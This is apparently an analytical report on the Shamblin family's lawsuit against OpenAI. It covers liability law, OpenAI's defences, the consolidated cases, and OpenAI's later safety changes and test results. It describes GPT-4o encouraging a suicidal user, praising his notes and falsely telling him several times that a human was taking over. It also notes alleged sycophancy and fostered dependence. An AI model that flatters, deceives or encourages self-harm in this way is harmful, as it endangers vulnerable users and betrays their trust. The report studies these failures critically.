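Shamblin's suicide makes it harder for the family to prove liability. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a widow alleged that the defendants had driven her husband to suicide by threatening and humiliating him. The California Court of Appeal held that people who intentionally cause serious distress can be liable if that distress is a substantial factor in a suicide. It set a stricter rule for negligence. A negligent defendant is not liable for a suicide if the victim understood what he was doing and could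 have stopped himself, but can be liable if the negligence caused an uncontrollable impulse.

This rule is difficult for the Shamblins because their best evidence of encouragement, the last conversation, also shows Zane joking, explaining his reasons and delaying his suicide. OpenAI could present that as self-control. The family's experts would need to say that depression, isolation and alcohol had taken away his control, and that GPT-4o was responsible for enough of that loss.

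McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025), a law firm's commentary on the case, reads the complaint as blaming GPT-4o for mental illness as well as suicide, which is the kind of link *Tate* requires. By the family's own account, Zane's depression and ChatGPT's more intimate style both appeared in late 2024, so either could have contributed to the other.

The family could argue that the stricter rule doesn't apply. *Tate* was about harassment, and its negligence rule fits cases where a defendant injures someone and that person later decides to die. ChatGPT was exchanging messages with Shamblin while he was still deciding when, and perhaps whether, to kill himself. A court might see that as a different kind of causation, but doing so would extend the law.

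OpenAI can also deny that it had any duty to prevent the suicide. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), parents sued pastors who had counselled their 24-year-old son before he killed himself. The California Supreme Court held that the pastors, who were not licensed therapists, had no duty to refer him to one. Courts had imposed duties to prevent suicide mainly on hospitals with a patient in their care, and the justices feared that a broader duty would deter people from offering counsel.

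But *Nally* was about failing to prevent a suicide, and the Shamblins' strongest allegation is that ChatGPT encouraged one. ChatGPT's false promise of a human might also help them, since people who undertake a rescue can be liable for doing it carelessly. Liability usually requires that the victim relied on the promise or that the attempt increased the danger. Zane already knew the promise was false, so reliance would be hard to show.

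In a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. OpenAI would struggle to argue this about Shamblin, who described his plan to ChatGPT for hours, but a court would still have to decide whether a company knows what a user tells its software.

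All this assumes that California law applies. Zane lived and died in Texas, and his parents live in Nevada. When state laws conflict, California judges ask which state's interests would suffer more if they set its law aside. Texas law would make parts of the case harder for the family. It requires proof of a safer alternative design, and its criminal law on assisting suicide covers aid but doesn't mention encouragement. Texas also gives defendants a defence when the suicide was the sole cause of the harm, unless their breach of a legal standard contributed. The family can argue that OpenAI made its decisions in San Francisco and that California has good reason to regulate its own companies.

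### OpenAI's defences

OpenAI has not publicised any answer to the Shamblins' complaint. The best guide to its likely defence is its November 2025 answer to a suit by the parents of Adam Raine, who died that April. The Raines make similar product liability and negligence claims but do not claim negligence per se. OpenAI blamed Adam's death on what it called his misuse of ChatGPT, cited its terms of use and his earlier suicidal thoughts, and invoked Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from liability for what other people post.

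Section 230 looks like the weakest of these defences. It covers information that someone else provides, whereas ChatGPT composed its replies to Shamblin. OpenAI could argue that the model drew on other people's writing and on his prompts, but the sentences at issue were new.

The First Amendment is a more serious obstacle, and the plaintiffs' lawyers expect OpenAI to raise it. The *McCollum* court held that the amendment protected Osbourne's songs, and OpenAI could argue that users have a similar right to receive a chatbot's words. The family can reply that they are challenging a design, or that free speech doesn't protect encouragement aimed at one suicidal person. The Massachusetts court rejected Carter's free-speech defence, but she meant what she wrote, so the lack of intention in the Shamblin case also makes that ruling harder for the family to rely on.

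OpenAI told the Raines that Adam had broken its terms of use by using ChatGPT without parental consent and by discussing self-harm. The first point can't apply to Shamblin, who was an adult. The second is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's Model Spec, which included instructions to let users who discuss self-harm feel heard. A company can hardly call a use unforeseeable after writing instructions for it. The Shamblins say they never agreed to any terms, and that any contract with Zane was unfair and void.

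Shamblin's prior risk is likely to matter more. California juries can lower damages according to the victim's share of responsibility, so a mixed history could reduce an award without defeating the claim. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to help more than 100 times, but it has no comparable record from Shamblin's last night.

### The coordinated proceeding

On November 14, 2025, the family's lawyers asked for one judge to handle their seven suits and the Raines' suit. *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, calls their motion "a partisan presentation", but OpenAI supported it. The Raines opposed it, as did First County Bank, which is suing for Suzanne Adams's estate. The law firm Edelson brought both of those suits.

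Judge Stephen Murphy approved the request on February 3, 2026. His order placed twelve cases in JCCP No. 5431, a coordinated proceeding that puts related suits from different California counties before one judge. The order also paused the cases and barred challenges to the complaints until a permanent judge took over. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counted 13 cases after the hearing. The extra one may be a suit by Taylor Rose Knowlton, which Murphy left out because he had no proof that the lawyers had given proper notice.

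The suits remain separate even though they are coordinated. Lawyers can question an OpenAI employee once and use the testimony in every case, and they expected to need testimony from at least 20 company witnesses, 15 experts and 25 others. What they learn about GPT-4o's design could help every family, but the Shamblins must still prove what caused Zane's death.

Judge Ethan Schulman, who now presides, approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs in August 2026 and warned them to work together "without undue disagreement or delay", according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). By December 1 the proceeding had grown to 33 suits, and Focal News still listed whether ChatGPT is a product or a service as a central legal question. News coverage to that date had not reported a ruling on whether the Shamblins' claims can go forward,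 a choice of test cases or a trial date.

State governments have made some of the same allegations. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on October 14. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the eight states cite sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company manipulated users and made them dependent. Texas has also sued OpenAI and Altman under its consumer protection law, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. The states mainly allege that OpenAI misled the public about safety, which they can try to prove without showing what caused any one person's death.

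## How has OpenAI responded, and do its changes meet the failures alleged?

OpenAI has said very little in public about Zane Shamblin himself. On the day his parents sued, it told Kuznia and colleagues that this was "an incredibly heartbreaking situation" and that it was reviewing the filings. It also said an update in early October 2025 had made ChatGPT better at recognising distress, calming conversations and guiding people towards help.

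In February 2026, OpenAI published a longer statement on the lawsuits, *An update on our mental health-related work*. OpenAI promised to handle the cases with care and asked people to "reserve judgment", because early filings often leave out relevant circumstances. It did not name any plaintiffs. The request is partly fair, since the Shamblins' lawyers left ChatGPT's clearest suggestion that Zane could stay alive out of their narrative. But OpenAI is better placed than anyone to fill such gaps, and it has not publicly said what is missing from the family's account.

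### What OpenAI changed

In late August 2025, on the day Adam Raine's parents sued, OpenAI pledged to improve how its models respond to distress and connect people with care. A week later it published a plan for the next 120 days. According to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025), the company was starting to send some conversations showing acute distress to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. OpenAI said these models applied safety guidelines more consistently. The plan also included protections for teenagers and a way for users to add trusted contacts. OpenAI released parental controls that September, but adults did not get the contact feature until May 2026, four months after the 120 days ended.

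On October 3, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-5, by then ChatGPT's default model. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), more than 170 mental health clinicians had helped by writing ideal replies, rating the model's answers and advising on policy. The company also expanded access to crisis hotlines, redirected sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones, and added reminders to take a break during long sessions. It revised the Model Spec to say that models should pay more attention to indirect signs of suicide risk and better respect users' real-world relationships. It also added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models, which closed a gap it had admitted to that spring.

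OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o when GPT-5 came out in August 2025, then restored it for subscribers after some paying users said they preferred its warmth. It removed the model from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, more than six months after Shamblin's death. OpenAI (2026) said it did so because only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day and newer models now offered what people had liked about it. It did not give safety as a reason, and it left the model available to software developers.

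In May 2026 OpenAI tried to address ChatGPT's difficulty in carrying caution from one chat into the next. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes that a specially trained model writes about earlier warning signs. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time, separately from memory, and ChatGPT uses them only when there is a serious safety concern.

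OpenAI changed the Model Spec again in October 2026, reorganising it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the aim is for models to use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) adds that care means attending to the circumstances of the people affected, and that a new subsection covers how models should use past conversations and memories to understand what someone wants.

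Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage warning against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval". OpenAI wants the model to consider how users might feel after more thought and help them reflect, without making the decision for them. When Shamblin asked why he was stalling, a model that followed this guidance would have explored the question instead of complimenting him. The guidance is less helpful when someone has thought about suicide for months and still says he wants to die, because respecting his stated choice is then the danger. Mowshowitz judges the new Model Spec similar in practice to the old one. GPT-4o's rules already prohibited encouraging self-harm, so better wording will help only if training makes the model follow it.

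### The October 2025 measurements

With its October update, OpenAI published an estimate that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* converts this to about 1.2 million people. OpenAI warned that such conversations are hard to detect and that its estimates could change significantly.

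| Measure | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance | Psychosis, mania and similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly users showing signs | 0.15% | 0.15% | 0.07% |
| Messages showing signs | 0.05% | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| Automated score, August GPT-5 | 77% | 50% | 27% |
| Automated score, October GPT-5 | 91% | 97% | 92% |
| Drop in undesired replies from GPT-4o to October GPT-5, graded by clinicians | 52% | 42% | 39% |
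| Estimated drop in faulty replies in real use | 65% | About 80% | 65% |

The automated scores are the share of replies that met OpenAI's standards in more than 1,000 difficult conversations for each subject. OpenAI chose cases likely to make a model fail, so a score of 91% doesn't mean that ChatGPT mishandles 9% of ordinary conversations about suicide. The rise from 77% to 91% was between two versions of GPT-5, so it doesn't measure how GPT-4o performed.

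Only the clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o. They graded a sample of 630 answers on suicide and self-harm and found 52% fewer undesired answers from the new model. OpenAI did not publish the underlying rates. If GPT-4o had failed in 60% of these cases, for example, the new model would still have failed in about 29%. The clinicians agreed with one another on what counted as a good reply only 71% to 77% of the time.

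A narrower set of tests, with other AI models as graders, checked only whether the model avoided content that OpenAI prohibits. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the pass rate rose from 87.4% to 93.3% on suicidal intent, and from 80.5% to 89.0% on requests for self-harm instructions.

OpenAI estimated that its latest models stayed more than 95% reliable in long conversations. The chart it published with that figure covers conversations in which users ask for instructions, so the estimate doesn't answer the Shamblins' central complaint. Shamblin wanted company rather than instructions, and a model could refuse every request for instructions while still praising a user's plan to die.

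OpenAI ran all of these tests itself, and the clinicians who graded replies belonged to its own network. The results are reasonable evidence that the October model was an improvement, but much weaker evidence of how safe it was.

### Tests of newer models

The largest outside test came in August 2026 from Transluce, a research lab that studies AI behaviour. It simulated more than 50,000 conversations between 157 invented users in crisis and 77 versions of models from several companies, and used automated judges to score the replies. The newer models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and they connected people with human support more often than models of GPT-4o's generation did. They reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of conversations, compared with 69% to 82% for a group of older models that included GPT-4o.

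Transluce could test GPT-4o only through the version for developers, so its results may not match what ChatGPT users saw. It also relied on OpenAI and other developers for data and special access, though it published its terms with them. More worrying for this case, it found that newer models still sometimes treat a suicidal person's situation as a task to help with. Some continued creative writing that seemed to be about the user's own suicide, and a few helped with farewell notes. ChatGPT praised the notes Shamblin had written, then spent much of his last night on a game about his death.

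Chatbots also have trouble with subtle signs of risk. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports on a test by the company Mpathic, for which 50 clinicians designed 300 role plays about suicide. The six models tested, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2, generally handled explicit risk better than ambiguous cases. Each role play lasted only 10 to 15 turns, so the test can't show how the models would behave after several hours of conversation.

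In the *DelusionEval* replays, which did add long histories, GPT-5.4 often failed to discourage self-harm. This is compatible with Transluce finding almost no endorsements, because a model can avoid endorsing suicide without discouraging it. GPT-4o actively approved of suicide in its conversations with Shamblin, so GPT-5.4's behaviour would still be an improvement.

OpenAI's own testing has moved towards realistic conversations too. In September 2026 it released a public test built with more than 80 mental health experts. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) describes the test as covering everyday struggles as well as emergencies. Its safety report for the October update of GPT-6, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), includes that test and another with simulated users who try to provoke bad replies. The family's lawyers had criticised OpenAI for scoring GPT-4o on one question at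 a time, and these tests partly address that criticism.

### The family's three demands

Besides damages, the Shamblins want an injunction, a court order that would change ChatGPT for everyone. Among other things, it would require OpenAI to report users' suicidal thoughts to their emergency contacts, include safety disclosures in its marketing, and make ChatGPT automatically end conversations when users discuss suicide or self-harm.

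OpenAI has not adopted the automatic cut-off. It trains ChatGPT to refuse dangerous requests, offer crisis resources and stay in the conversation. In a sample reply OpenAI published in October 2025, ChatGPT gives a frightened, delusional user the 988 number and then writes, "Let's keep talking."

The best argument for a cut-off is that, unlike a model's training, it couldn't weaken over hours of intimate conversation. But it would still depend on detecting the danger. A cut-off that worked as the family intends would have ended Shamblin's last chat around midnight. One that relied on whatever triggered ChatGPT's crisis messages that night wouldn't have ended the chat until 4:08 am, when he was in acute danger and would then have been alone.

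False alarms would also be common, because suicidal messages are rare. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages show suicidal thoughts. At that rate, a filter that classified 99% of all messages correctly would catch about 495 of the 500 real cases in a million messages, but it would also flag almost 10,000 others. Showing a hotline number by mistake does little harm, but a mistaken cut-off could end a conversation with someone grieving for a friend. People who do need help might also learn to avoid the words that trigger a cut-off. A narrower rule looks better. The chatbot would stop the jokes, games and praise as soon as someone describes a plan, but keep offering brief support and a way to reach a person.

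OpenAI has partly adopted the second demand. Its *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that lets an adult name one other adult, who must accept the invitation within a week. If automated systems detect a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that OpenAI may alert the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Trained staff then review the case, aiming to finish within an hour. If they share the concern, the contact receives a short message, with no quotations from the chat, saying that self-harm came up and encouraging them to check in.

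The family wants this reporting to be mandatory, and Shamblin's case shows why. Someone hiding from his family may never name a contact. His parents were already worried in June, but they did not know what he was telling ChatGPT. An alert after his June 2 messages would have given them that information more than seven weeks before he died. On the last night, an hour-long review could still have left about three hours to act, although his parents were several states away and might have been asleep when the alert arrived.

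Compulsory alerts could reveal an adult's private thoughts to an abusive partner or a hostile parent, and the fear of exposure could stop people from admitting to suicidal thoughts. Human review reduces false alarms, but strangers then read some of a user's most private messages. A reasonable compromise would be for ChatGPT to ask every adult to choose a contact when they sign up, and again at the first sign of risk, while letting them refuse. OpenAI's announcement describes only a setting that users can turn on.

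On the third demand, OpenAI has published some frank warnings in blog posts and safety reports, including an admission that safeguards can weaken in long conversations. Few users read these documents, and in its posts about these changes, OpenAI does not mention adding the warnings to its marketing. Disclosure would take little effort and leave people free to decide. The Lanier Law Firm argues that Zane, a computer science student, would have understood even a small warning.

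A warning in an advertisement would probably have come too late for Shamblin by July 2025, and a vague one might mainly protect OpenAI from later lawsuits. A warning would be more useful during a long, personal chat, when ChatGPT could remind the user that its replies become less reliable as the conversation goes on.

### The last night under the new safeguards

Several of OpenAI's protections would not have covered Shamblin, because he was an adult. Parental controls, and the alerts parents can receive through them, apply to teenagers' accounts. OpenAI also estimates users' ages to identify those under 18, and tells its models to take extra care with them on matters such as self-harm and requests to keep dangerous secrets. These protections may not be enough even for teenagers. Bonifacic (2026), in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*, reported that Common Sense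 Media had found failures in five key areas.

OpenAI has promised adults more freedom. When it announced GPT-4o's retirement, it said it was working to reduce "overly cautious or preachy" replies and developing a version of ChatGPT for people over 18. Altman had said in October 2025 that ChatGPT would treat people in a mental health crisis very differently from other adults. That distinction depends on ChatGPT recognising the crisis, which it did not do for most of Shamblin's last night.

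A current model would probably have recognised Shamblin's intent much sooner, because he said early on that he was about to end his life and newer models are best at handling explicit statements of this kind. The retraining, the redirection to safer models and the wider use of hotline messages all make a four-hour wait for the hotline number less likely. But ChatGPT had already given him the number in June, and his family's lawyers do not know whether he ever called it. Ending the encouragement in the rest of the conversation would have mattered more than showing the number earlier.

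It is harder to rule out that ChatGPT would again return to praise less than a minute after the last crisis message. OpenAI's May 2026 update is meant to address this sort of failure by training ChatGPT to consider earlier warning signs in its later replies. In OpenAI's internal tests, safe responses improved by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by 39% when the signs were spread over several chats. OpenAI didn't publish the starting rates, so outsiders can't tell how many replies were still unsafe. Safety summaries might help even if resending an edited message had removed the crisis messages from ChatGPT's view, but only if OpenAI's system writes and applies a summary within seconds. The company hasn't said whether it does.

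OpenAI does not explain in any of these posts why ChatGPT told Shamblin five times that a human was taking over, or say whether it has removed that message. Trained reviewers now work on Trusted Contact, but they alert the contact a user has named and don't join the chat, so the message would still be false. An adult who hasn't named a contact still has to call or text the hotline themselves.
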